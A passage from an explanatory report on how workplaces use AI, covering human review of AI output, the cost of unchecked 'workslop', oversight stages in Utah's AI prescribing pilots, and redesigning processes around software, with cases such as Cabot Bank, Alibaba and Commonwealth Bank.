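Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI if they are good at the task themselves, but not otherwise. If so, human checking will improve accuracy less as AI overtakes people at more tasks. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how many offices use AI.

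Comparing the pairs with the better of the person or the AI alone sets a high standard, since an office may not know in advance which that is. The pairs did worse only when deciding between fixed options. In tasks such as writing, they did slightly better than either alone, although that gain could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

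Newer evidence suggests that the problem is not disappearing. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the results may contain errors.

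Only 171 of those 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Studies without that test can show that AI helps people, but not that people improve on the AI. For example, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, gave 162 freelance administrators tasks on the rules for who can log in to a company's systems. Those who saw a Microsoft agent's suggestions were 48% more accurate, and took 43% less time for the same accuracy. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, didn't test the agent alone and note that they didn't measure over-reliance on it.

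### Errors passed on to colleagues

Someone who skips the check can still save time if a colleague has to deal with the consequences. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) popularised the word "workslop" in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. Gizmodo quotes them as writing that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver".

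According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% of American desk workers had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. At two hours per incident, sending the AI's routine letters unchecked can lose the office time. A clerk who does this spends one minute on each letter instead of ten, saving nine. But if 10% of the letters are bad and each takes a colleague two hours to resolve, colleagues spend an average of 12 minutes per letter, and the office loses three minutes per letter overall.

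The figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in August and September 2025, and there are several reasons to treat them as rough:

- Respondents reported what they believed they had received. Nobody examined the documents, and people can't reliably tell whether a bad report came from AI or from a careless colleague.
- They estimated the two hours from memory.
- The survey had no comparison with the time people spent on colleagues' poor work before AI.
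- BetterUp sells a service that it presents as a solution, and BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives a different sample size, 1,004.

The published costs are also easy to misread. BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures fit together only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $75 a month. If it applied to every employee, the total would be about $22 million a year.

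The survey is stronger evidence that workslop is a common complaint than it is of how much workslop costs. According to Fortune (2025), about half of the respondents also thought colleagues who sent workslop were less creative, capable or reliable, so Almog's workers had some reason to worry about their image.

### Robodebt and checking by the public

An organisation can also pass the checking on to the public, as the Australian government's Robodebt scheme did from 2015 to 2019. The scheme used software with fixed rules, rather than AI, to find welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

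Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The scheme divided the yearly income by the number of fortnights, a method called income averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she received benefits for the other 13. Her yearly income was A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000, although both her reports and the tax office's total were right.

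Before Robodebt, officials looked into such discrepancies and could ask employers for payroll records. Under the scheme, the government asked people to explain the discrepancies themselves. If they didn't reply, or could no longer find payslips from several years earlier, the government could use the average to calculate a debt.

This reduced the government's checking work by shifting it to people who often had fewer records and less time. It also hid the error rate, because when somebody doesn't object, the organisation can't tell whether the debt is correct or the person never saw the letter. Counting successful objections will therefore make the software look more accurate than it is. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and in 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million.

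### Utah's prescribing pilot

In Utah, by contrast, an AI prescribing pilot makes the company's doctors responsible for reviewing its output, and reduces their reviews in stages. The company, Nolla Health, has an AI that prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne that isn't severe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages:

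| Stage | What the doctor reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| 500 patients | Prescriptions the AI has issued | Afterwards, every day |
| Later patients | A sample | Afterwards, every week |

Only the first stage is checking in the strict sense, but at every stage the AI must pass cases outside its limits to a person. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that an AI normally has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians before it moves to lighter review, and that it does not advance if it misses a benchmark.

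The first stage can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake for one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake. For the first 500 patients the chance falls to 8%, but by that point the doctor sees a mistake only after it has happened. This may be acceptable for acne creams from a short approved list, where most mistakes do little harm, but it would be much harder to justify for drugs that can kill.

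Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the clinicians form their own opinion first. If they see the AI's answer before deciding, some may go along with it, as the radiologists did.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that about 10% at random. The agreement originally required doctors to review only 250 renewals in total, so the AI could have qualified on common drugs and then renewed rare ones that no doctor had checked. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to the regulators with concerns about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response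 to Board Concerns* (2026).

With a 10% sample, a single wrong renewal has a 90% chance of not being reviewed. But if a fault affects 30 renewals, there is a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. Sampling is therefore good for finding repeated faults but does little to protect any one patient. Nolla's pilot is a useful model of how to reduce checking, but it runs until October 2027 and is not yet evidence that doing so is safe.

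### Remedies that researchers have tested

The 2024 meta-analysis found that explaining the AI's answer, a popular remedy, made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that people also need to learn whether the AI was right. They found that participants received the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 papers in that meta-analysis.

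Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when participants received explanations but no correct answers (g = −0.31). Pairs tended to do better when participants received both explanations and correct answers (g = 0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received the answers, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

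The idea is plausible for offices, where a clerk who approves an invoice may never hear that it was wrong. An office could tell clerks about errors found later, or mix in invoices with known errors and show the clerks which ones they missed. None of these studies tested that in an office.

Another remedy is to make people think about the task before they see an answer. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 workers write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, a randomly chosen group had to set out their goals and divide the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. Their first briefs were better organised and more useful than the other group's. They also wrote better second briefs, when these steps were no longer required, and there was some evidence that they remembered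 more about the topics three days later.

The experiment measured writing quality, so it doesn't show that the questions help people catch a wrong figure. Participants who had to answer the questions wrote better briefs, but they found the work more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. A company that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer could easily reject the one that helps them most.

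## Redesigning the process around the software

A company can often spend less on checking by changing the process so that it needs fewer checks, instead of changing the software. It can drop steps, reorder them or divide them differently between people. Such changes sometimes save more than the software does, but they are harder to undo than installing a new program on somebody's desktop.

### Adding a tool, automating and redesigning

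A company adds a tool when the same people keep doing the same steps with help from software. In the Copilot experiment, for example, people spent less time on email but did the same mix of tasks. A company automates a process as it stands when software takes over existing steps without changing their order. It redesigns the process when it adds or removes steps, reorders them, or divides them differently between jobs.

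The invoice for the forty office chairs could go through any of these changes:

| Change | What the company does | What the clerk does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add a tool | Has a chatbot draft queries to suppliers | The same steps, some of them faster |
| Automate the process as it stands | Has a robot key in and match invoices | Whatever the robot can't finish |
| Drop steps | Pays from the order and the delivery record, without an invoice | Very little, for most orders |
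| Change the order | Has a manager approve each purchase before ordering, not when the invoice arrives | The same steps, without waiting for a signature |
| Divide the work differently | Gives each clerk a few suppliers to handle from order to payment | More kinds of step, for fewer suppliers |

Automation and redesign can be hard to tell apart. If a robot takes over data entry from ten clerks, all their jobs change, even though nobody has planned new ones. The change becomes a redesign when a manager decides how to divide the remaining work, for instance by giving all the exceptions to two clerks who specialise in them. Similarly, AI that reads and keys in an invoice in one go still has to get the total from the page into the system, whereas an electronic invoice removes the reading step.

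Deep changes seem uncommon so far. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) cites a study of large American companies in the S&P 500 that found 11% had deeply integrated AI into their business processes. This figure is only a rough guide to how many have redesigned those processes, since a company can deeply integrate AI into a process without otherwise changing it.

### Cheque imaging on two floors of a bank

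Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied two departments of one of the 20 largest American banks, which they call Cabot Bank. Its processing centre handled 2.8 million cheques a day. In the mid-1990s the bank began photographing every cheque and storing the image on a central computer, so that several people could view the same cheque at once. It also bought software that could read the amounts. The researchers held 25 interviews over 15 months, watched people work for about ten hours in each department, and obtained staffing and wage records from the managers.

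The department downstairs processed ordinary deposits. Before imaging, a proof machine operator removed the staples from a bundle of cheques, keyed in the amounts, compared the total with the deposit slip and tracked down any mistake. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of the cheques. Managers divided the rest of the operator's work into three narrower jobs, on the equipment vendor's advice.

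| Job | Staff per million cheques | Hourly pay, in 1998 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator, 1988 | 67 | $10.03 |
| Cheque preparer, 1998 | 16 | $9.51 |
| Keyer of amounts the software couldn't read, 1998 | 15 | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy |
| Image balancer, who traces mistakes, 1998 | 22 | $11.00 |

The new jobs needed 53 people per million cheques, about a fifth fewer than before. Nobody lost their job in the change, because the bank was buying other banks and had more cheques to process.

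The department upstairs dealt with exceptions, such as overdrafts, requests to stop a payment and large cheques whose signatures needed verifying. Each clerk handled one kind. A customer who was short of money might write several cheques and then try to stop them, and three clerks would end up searching the same boxes for the same cheque, each knowing only part of the customer's situation. The bank sometimes charged such customers two fees by mistake.

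The vice-president in charge wanted more than faster searches. Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about their jobs, and the clerks agreed that one person should handle all the exceptions on a given customer's account. The bank gave them 80 hours of training and combined the narrow jobs into a broader one. It started before the images were available, which makes it possible to see part of the effect of the new jobs separately. These are the numbers of clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions a day:

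| | Paper cheques | Digital images |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow jobs | 650 | Not tried |
| Broad jobs | 530 | 470 |

Autor and colleagues credit two thirds of the saving to the reorganisation and one third to imaging, but that split depends on which change came first. Both changes cut the time clerks spent looking for paper. Because the reorganisation came first, it was credited with eliminating searches that imaging would also have eliminated. If imaging had come first and reduced the number of clerks needed by 100, the reorganisation would have reduced it by only 80 more, and imaging would look like the bigger cause.

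The number of clerks fell by 28%, but the hourly wage bill fell by only about 8%, from roughly $6,900 to $6,300, because average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour. The true saving was probably somewhat larger, because the $10.64 average leaves out the fifth of the staff in higher grades. Managers also began recruiting graduates for this department, which they had not done before.

### What the bank shows about managers' choices

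The bank used the same imaging technology in both departments, but jobs became narrower downstairs and broader upstairs. The technology therefore left room for more than one way of dividing the remaining work. However, the two departments did different things, and rules requiring banks to return paper cheques limited what managers could do downstairs. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the work itself rather than anyone's preference.

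Comparing banks would give better evidence that managers have a choice in how they design jobs. One Cabot manager told the researchers that some other banks had introduced imaging but kept their exceptions clerks in narrow jobs. If so, managers with the same technology and the same kind of work chose differently. The researchers had no data on how those banks fared, so the case can't show which design works better. It also can't show how often managers choose broad jobs, or whether competition eventually pushes every bank towards the same design. Autor and colleagues suspected that broad jobs would prevail, but wrote that it was too early to know.

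Managers still have this kind of influence over AI. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos. Those who watched a summary of evidence that AI displaces workers were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt or promote it than those who watched a neutral video. They also planned slightly lower staffing, so the information didn't simply make them choose people over software. The managers stated these intentions minutes after watching, and their answers may not predict what they do at work.

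### A model of ordered steps

A manager who redesigns a process has to decide which steps to give to software together. Demirer and colleagues offer a way to calculate this. In their model, every step must be done in a fixed order. A manual step takes a known time. In an assisted step, the AI keeps trying until it gets the step right, and a person checks each attempt.

AI that succeeds with probability q needs 1/q attempts on average, so one assisted step takes

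expected time = time to instruct and check one attempt ÷ q

A chain of n steps, where the person checks only the last output, takes

expected time = time to instruct and check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but doesn't add a check, so the amount of checking work is closer to fixed for the whole chain than proportional to the number of steps.

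According to Demirer and colleagues, a company's jobs and wages are fixed in the short run, and it can only choose which steps AI does. In the long run, it can also move steps from one job to another, which changes the skills each job needs and how much it pays.

### When AI should do a step that a person does faster

Suppose an analyst has to analyse some sales figures and then write a report on them. The analysis takes 8 minutes by hand and the report takes 30. With AI, either step takes 10 minutes per attempt, including instructing the AI and checking its output, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time on each.

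Taken alone, the analysis is a job for the analyst, because with AI it would take 10 ÷ 0.9, or 11.1 minutes. The report is clearly a job for the AI. Putting the two together changes the answer:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst analyses, the AI drafts the report | 8 + 10 ÷ 0.9 | 19.1 minutes |
| The AI does both, with a check after each | 10 ÷ 0.9 + 10 ÷ 0.9 | 22.2 minutes |
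| The AI does both, with one check at the end | 10 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9) | 12.3 minutes |

The AI should do both the analysis and the report, even though the analyst is faster at the analysis. The analyst has to check the report anyway, and having the AI do the analysis too adds only 1.2 minutes, for the extra failed attempts. If the AI's success rate at analysis were below about 58%, the chain would take longer than 19.1 minutes and the analyst should do the analysis instead.

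A chain can even include a step that AI usually gets wrong. In a three-step example from Demirer and colleagues, the first step takes a person 25 minutes, and AI almost always gets it right. The second takes a person 6 minutes, and AI succeeds only 30% of the time. Giving AI all three steps takes 15.6 minutes, against 35.4 if a person does the first two. AI does the 6-minute step because it lies between the 25-minute step and the final check. Without the 25-minute step, a person should do the 6-minute one.

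These savings assume that the check reveals every mistake, including those in steps nobody looked at, and the last section gives good reason to doubt that. Suppose the analyst notices every fault in the drafting but only half of the faulty analyses. About one in 19 of the reports the analyst accepts would then rest on a wrong analysis. The expected time would fall to 11.7 minutes, because the analyst would send fewer reports back. A company that measures only time would therefore mistake careless checking for greater efficiency.

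Checking a chain properly may also take longer than checking only its last step. In this example, the chain stays faster only if the check takes less than about 15.5 minutes. The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. That is reasonable if the AI made a one-off mistake, but trying again won't help if the sales file leaves out two shops.

### Why the order of the steps matters

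Because chains consist of neighbouring steps, two processes with the same steps can gain different amounts from AI. Demirer and colleagues show this with four steps. AI finds two of them fairly easy and two hard:

| Kind of step | Time by hand | Time to check one attempt | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for AI | 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 70% | 8.6 minutes |
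| Hard for AI | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30% | 11.7 minutes |

No single step is worth giving to the AI on its own. If easy and hard steps alternate, a person should do all four steps, which takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the AI can do them as a chain in 12.2 minutes, which cuts the whole process to 24.2 minutes.

A process is fragmented when the steps that suit AI are scattered through it. To measure this in real data, Demirer and colleagues use

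fragmentation = (all steps − exposed steps + blocks of exposed steps) ÷ all steps

where a block is an unbroken run of exposed steps. A process with five steps, two of them exposed and next to each other, scores (5 − 2 + 1) ÷ 5, or 0.8. If the same two steps are apart, they form two blocks and the score is 1. An exposure score that only counts steps would rate the two processes the same.

An office can sometimes reduce fragmentation by moving a human step. If a manager initials each invoice after one program reads it and before another matches it, the second program has to wait. Moving the manager's step to the end would let the software work without interruption, but the manager would see an obviously bogus invoice later.

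The model compares different orders of steps but doesn't let the company choose one, and it assumes that every step is necessary. It therefore leaves out the cheapest kind of redesign, which is removing a step, as O2 did with its order checks.

### Testing the model on real processes

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the short-run model. To build one dataset, they treated each occupation in O*NET as a process and its tasks as the steps. They measured exposure to AI with scores from Eloundou and her co-authors, and actual AI use with Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

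The other set was the Process Classification Framework of the American Productivity & Quality Center. It lists the steps of business processes such as procurement and order management, in the order that practitioners documented. The researchers used 13,482 steps in 525 groups. The framework has no information about AI, so they matched each step with the most similar O*NET task and copied that task's labels.

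| Prediction | Occupations, with the order from a language model | Business processes, with the documented order |
|---|---|---|
| AI does steps in unbroken runs | Runs average 1.45 steps, more than in random arrangements | Runs average 1.16 steps, more than in random arrangements |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the one next to it | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely, allowing for the kind of occupation or task | Too few comparable steps to test |
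| More fragmented processes use less AI, for the same exposure | No detectable effect | 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use for each standard deviation of fragmentation |

The order of the occupational tasks is a weakness because a language model partly made up the order that the researchers wanted to test. They tried ten other prompts and reached the same conclusions. Their method also recovered much of the known order in the documented processes and in eight logs of real work. So where tasks do have an order, the model's version is probably not badly wrong. But many occupations have no set order, and an accounts clerk, for example, doesn't need to finish the invoices before starting on the expense claims.

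The data on AI use are a bigger problem. They show which tasks people bring to Claude, and the researchers counted tasks the same way whether AI assisted with them or automated them. If two neighbouring steps both use AI, they could be a chain, or a person could have checked both. Neighbouring steps also tend to be similar, so AI that is good at one will often be good at the next. Comparing similar tasks in different occupations reduces this second problem but doesn't remove it.

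Fragmentation had a clear effect only in processes where practitioners had documented the order of the steps. One would expect this if fragmentation matters and the language model's ordering is too rough to show it. However, only 4% of the steps in the documented processes have a label for AI use, and all of those labels were copied from O*NET. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations. The results fit their model, but don't yet show that companies assign adjacent steps to AI to reduce checking.

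### Why better AI may change little at first

In the example of the analyst's report, the gains from better AI don't arrive steadily. Suppose that only the AI's success rate on the analysis improves:

| AI's success rate on the analysis | Time for the chain | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37.0 minutes | The analyst does the analysis, 19.1 minutes in total |
| 50% | 22.2 minutes | The analyst does the analysis, 19.1 minutes in total |
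| 60% | 18.5 minutes | Chain, 18.5 minutes |
| 75% | 14.8 minutes | Chain, 14.8 minutes |
| 90% | 12.3 minutes | Chain, 12.3 minutes |

The improvement from 30% to 50% saves no time, because the analyst still does that step. Once the success rate passes 58%, every further improvement saves time. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI improves at two steps at once. Just above the point where a chain becomes worthwhile, a small improvement saves nearly 30 times as much time as it does just below it.

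A company gets this gain only if it changes the process once the AI is good enough. If the analyst keeps doing the analysis out of habit, the work will still take 19.1 minutes, however good the AI becomes at analysis. A trial of a better model in the old process would then find no benefit from better analysis, and managers could wrongly conclude that the model was useless.

Demirer and colleagues connect this to the productivity J-curve, the observation that technologies such as electricity brought modest gains until factories reorganised around them. Their model can explain a slow start but not a temporary fall in productivity while people learn a new process, because it assumes that reorganising costs nothing.

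### Where one job ends and the next begins

Over a longer period, a company can also change who does what. In the model, a worker's pay reflects all the skills the job requires, and the company pays for them the whole time, even when the worker is using only one. Dividing the work between specialists avoids this, but they have to pass work on to each other, and explaining what they have done takes time. Demirer and colleagues write the cost of one job as

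cost = total skill required × (time on tasks + time to hand over)

Suppose one task needs skills worth €20 an hour, another needs skills worth €10 an hour, and each takes an hour. Two specialists cost €30, plus €20 for every hour the first spends handing over the work. One person with both sets of skills costs €30 an hour for two hours, or €60. Combining the jobs is cheaper only if the hand-off takes more than an hour and a half.

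This makes broad jobs look very expensive, because the formula adds up the skills as if they never overlapped. At Cabot Bank, clerks who learned to handle every kind of exception earned about 27% more on average than clerks who had handled one kind, not several times as much. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say their argument requires only that each added task take some added skill.

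In the model, AI could make jobs either broader or narrower. A worker who only has to check the end of a chain of tasks needs fewer skills, which makes it easier to add other tasks to the job. But AI can also summarise the work for the next person, which makes it easier to keep the tasks in separate jobs. At the bank, images made cheques easy to pass on, and managers downstairs divided the work further. Upstairs, images helped little because the difficulty was that no clerk knew the whole history of an account.

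### Startups that learned to reorganise around AI

Much of the evidence that organisation matters comes from case studies. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) examined 51 of them and wrote that companies with the same technology had vastly different results, which is believable. Their claim that "the difference was never the AI model" is too strong, because better models have clearly increased the share of projects that agents can complete, and case studies can't rule out other differences between the companies.

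*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a much better test, an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard), all the startups received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI. The others attended general entrepreneurship workshops.

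| Result | Startups that studied reorganisation, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside investment | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. One field-services startup rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a sequence of AI modules. Another startup built a single AI process that sorted cases, checked compliance and priced bids. That startup's revenue went from zero to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

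Because both groups had the same tools and training, access to AI can't explain the difference. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so a typical startup can't expect to double its revenue. Many young companies also earn so little that a few customers can raise revenue by a large percentage.

Established offices differ from startups, which have few old systems, few staff who would have to change jobs, and a founder who can change everything quickly. The experiment also tested the effect of learning about reorganisation. Some of the startups may have reorganised their work, while others found more places to use AI in what they already did. The experiment is still the best evidence that companies fail to find valuable uses for tools they already have.

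Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that startups built around AI were 25% smaller than others of the same age and industry, with hierarchies half a level flatter. AI may not be the cause of these differences, because the companies chose their own design and often make different products.

### Two changes in customer service

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has tried both adding AI to its customer service process and redesigning the process. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tool helped staff identify the customer's problem and propose a solution, while staff handled the later stages of the conversation without it.

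*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a redesign that Alibaba tested in August 2024 by randomly dividing 647 customer service workers into two groups for 17 days. The 302 workers in one group supervised an AI agent on chats suitable for it and handled all other chats themselves. Alibaba also changed its pay rules so that a suitable chat earned staff the same amount, and counted equally towards their workload, whether or not the agent handled it. Otherwise, workers might have taken chats away from the agent to protect their pay.

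The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba extended the new process to all its customer service workers. The rollout is weak evidence that the process succeeded, because the company had little time to analyse 680,676 chats. But the randomised comparison made it possible to learn the redesign's effects.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed its staffing on much weaker evidence. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its phone enquiry line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports.

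Even if that figure was right, it doesn't obviously justify cutting 45 jobs. That is about nine calls a day per job. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week are about 333 hours of work, enough for roughly nine full-time posts. To justify cutting 45, the bank would have needed calls to be much longer or call volume to fall much further later on.

The union said the figure was wrong. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. In August the bank admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the 45 jobs redundant. It apologised and let the staff choose whether to stay or leave with a payment.

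The bank reversed the job cuts but kept using AI. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that the bank is extending an AI agent that directs customers to the right kind of support. The episode is an example of a company automating some calls and assuming that fewer people could immediately handle the remaining work. It doesn't show that voice bots fail in general.

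### The case against redesign

Redesign disrupts work that people already do well. Even adding a tool can do this, and *Generative AI in Action* gives some evidence that AI interrupted the routines of Alibaba's best customer service workers. A redesign asks everyone to learn a new routine at once. At Cabot Bank, training 530 clerks for 80 hours each took 42,400 hours. The new jobs saved 120 posts, or about 4,800 hours a week, so the bank recovered the training time in about nine weeks. Few redesigns are likely to recover it so quickly, and the calculation leaves out mistakes and delays while clerks were learning.

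Companies can also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. The staff at Commonwealth Bank knew the phones were busy while managers were planning for fewer calls. The Cabot managers avoided this kind of mistake by asking the clerks first, and the clerks came up with the central idea of the new design. If the people who know the exceptions leave before the new process has been through its first difficult month, the company may have to hire them back.

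Some employers have rehired staff after cutting jobs because of AI, Bussewitz (2026) reports in an Associated Press article. The Swedish payments company Klarna started recruiting customer service staff again after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too much on a chatbot. Ford hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers when AI tools for quality control fell short. Managers told Robert Half, a recruitment firm that earns money when companies hire, that they had refilled jobs because the work needed human oversight or skills such as managing relationships. Nobody knows how common these reversals are.

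Another objection is that a redesign may not need AI. At Cabot Bank, the largest measured saving came while the clerks were still working with paper, and O2 saved work by abolishing checks before it had any robots. A company that simplifies its process and installs AI in the same month can easily credit the AI with the savings from both. The startup experiment can't show whether reorganising would have helped without AI, because every startup had AI.

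This objection is weaker than it seems if the new technology gets a company to simplify. Cabot's managers could have reorganised in the late 1980s, but they were busy absorbing other banks. They may have found the change worthwhile only once they knew imaging was coming. A company can still make the simple changes first and count the hours again before it buys the software. It then knows what the software adds, and doesn't pay to automate steps it could have dropped.

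## The work that remains for people

A process usually still needs people, however far a company redesigns it. The remaining work consists of handling exceptions, checking results, dealing with other people, maintaining the software, and doing new work that becomes worthwhile because output is cheaper.

| Remaining work | Clerk | Analyst | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Finds out why an invoice and an order disagree | Explains a figure that looks wrong | Decides a case that no rule covers |
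| Checking | Compares the record with the invoice | Asks which shops are in the file | Questions a recommendation before acting on it |
| Contact | Calls the supplier | Finds out what the manager wants to know | Negotiates the contract |
| Maintenance | Reports a layout that the software misreads | Updates the script for the monthly report | Changes the tolerance |
| New work | Queries small overcharges | Studies each product separately | Compares more suppliers |

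New work is easy to overlook because nobody did it before. Suppose an analysis of late deliveries would save a company €100 but cost €300 in analyst time, so nobody orders it. If AI cuts the cost to €40, the analysis becomes worthwhile, and the analyst has one more result to check and explain.

Customer contact often makes up more of the job once software takes over the paperwork. *Robotic Process Automation and Its Effect*, a master's thesis on a Finnish insurer, describes how contact-centre staff handed tasks such as ending contracts and extending payment deadlines to four robots. The staff still deal with customers by phone, email and message. People who aren't programmers can also maintain robots. O2's back-office staff built the company's robots, and Siemon and Kedziora studied whether accountants could retrain as entry-level RPA developers.

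Some of the remaining work moves outside the company. If the chair supplier has to type its invoice into the buyer's web form, the buyer's clerk no longer keys it in, but someone at the supplier does.

### A clerk's day when 80% of invoices pass untouched

Suppose five clerks process 500 invoices a day. Of these, 400 are ordinary and take three minutes each, while 100 have a problem and take 12 minutes each. The company then installs software that finishes all the ordinary ones.

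| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices that clerks handle each day | 500 | 100 |
| Total hours of clerks' work | 40 | 20 |
| Average time per invoice | 4.8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Invoices one clerk can handle in eight hours | 100 | 40 |
| Share of a clerk's time spent on problems | Half | All |

The software handles 80% of the invoices but removes only half the work. A manager who counts invoices per clerk would think the clerks had slowed down by 60%, although they deal with each kind of invoice as fast as before.

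The average invoice that clerks handle is harder only because they no longer handle the easy ones. The easy invoices were also four hours a day of undemanding work between the difficult cases. Clerks learned from them what a normal bill from each supplier looks like, and a clerk who no longer sees them may take longer to notice what is odd about the others. If each problem took 15 minutes instead of 12, the remaining work would rise from 20 hours to 25.

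Some exceptions are easy for a person to handle. Software may fail on faint print that a clerk can read at a glance. At Cabot Bank, some staff spent their days on the simple task of keying in amounts the software couldn't read. An office should find out why its software passes cases to people before assuming that the remaining work needs experts.

Analysts can face the same change when a script produces the ordinary monthly reports and they see only the strange months. Managers have worked this way for much longer. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

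### Salespeople who got only the serious customers

A field experiment at a telemarketing company tested what happens when software takes over the easy part of a job. *From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, describes agents who sold credit cards by telephone. The work involved first finding people who might be interested and then persuading them to buy. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025), from Temple University's Translational Research Center, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers either to teams in which a chatbot did the first stage or to all-human teams. They also divided the 40 agents into a more skilled and a less skilled group.

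The teams with the chatbot sold nearly twice as many cards. Their agents also successfully answered 2.33 times as many questions that fell outside the chatbot's training, which the researchers used as a measure of creativity.

In interviews with 28 agents, both skilled and less skilled agents said the work had become harder. Before the chatbot, they had spent most of their time trying to reach people and dealing with those who hung up. With it, almost every call was a real conversation. Skilled agents were elated, wrote new sales scripts and mostly wanted the company to use more AI. Less skilled agents felt nervous and demoralised, and many didn't want the company to expand its use of AI.

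Luo and colleagues write that all groups of agents performed better on sales calls with AI, yet the less skilled agents complained that they were less successful at persuading people. Both can be true. Suppose an agent used to reach ten interested people a day and sell to two of them. If the chatbot now finds 40 interested people and the agent sells to five, the agent makes more than twice as many sales but also hears "no" after a full conversation from 35 people instead of eight.

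The experiment is good evidence that the new division of work raised sales. It is weaker evidence that creativity was the reason, because the researchers randomised only the use of the chatbot, and agents also spent far more of their time with likely buyers, which could also have raised sales. The chatbot followed a script, whereas a current language model could probably answer many of the unexpected questions, leaving agents with fewer and different calls.

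### Who receives the exceptions

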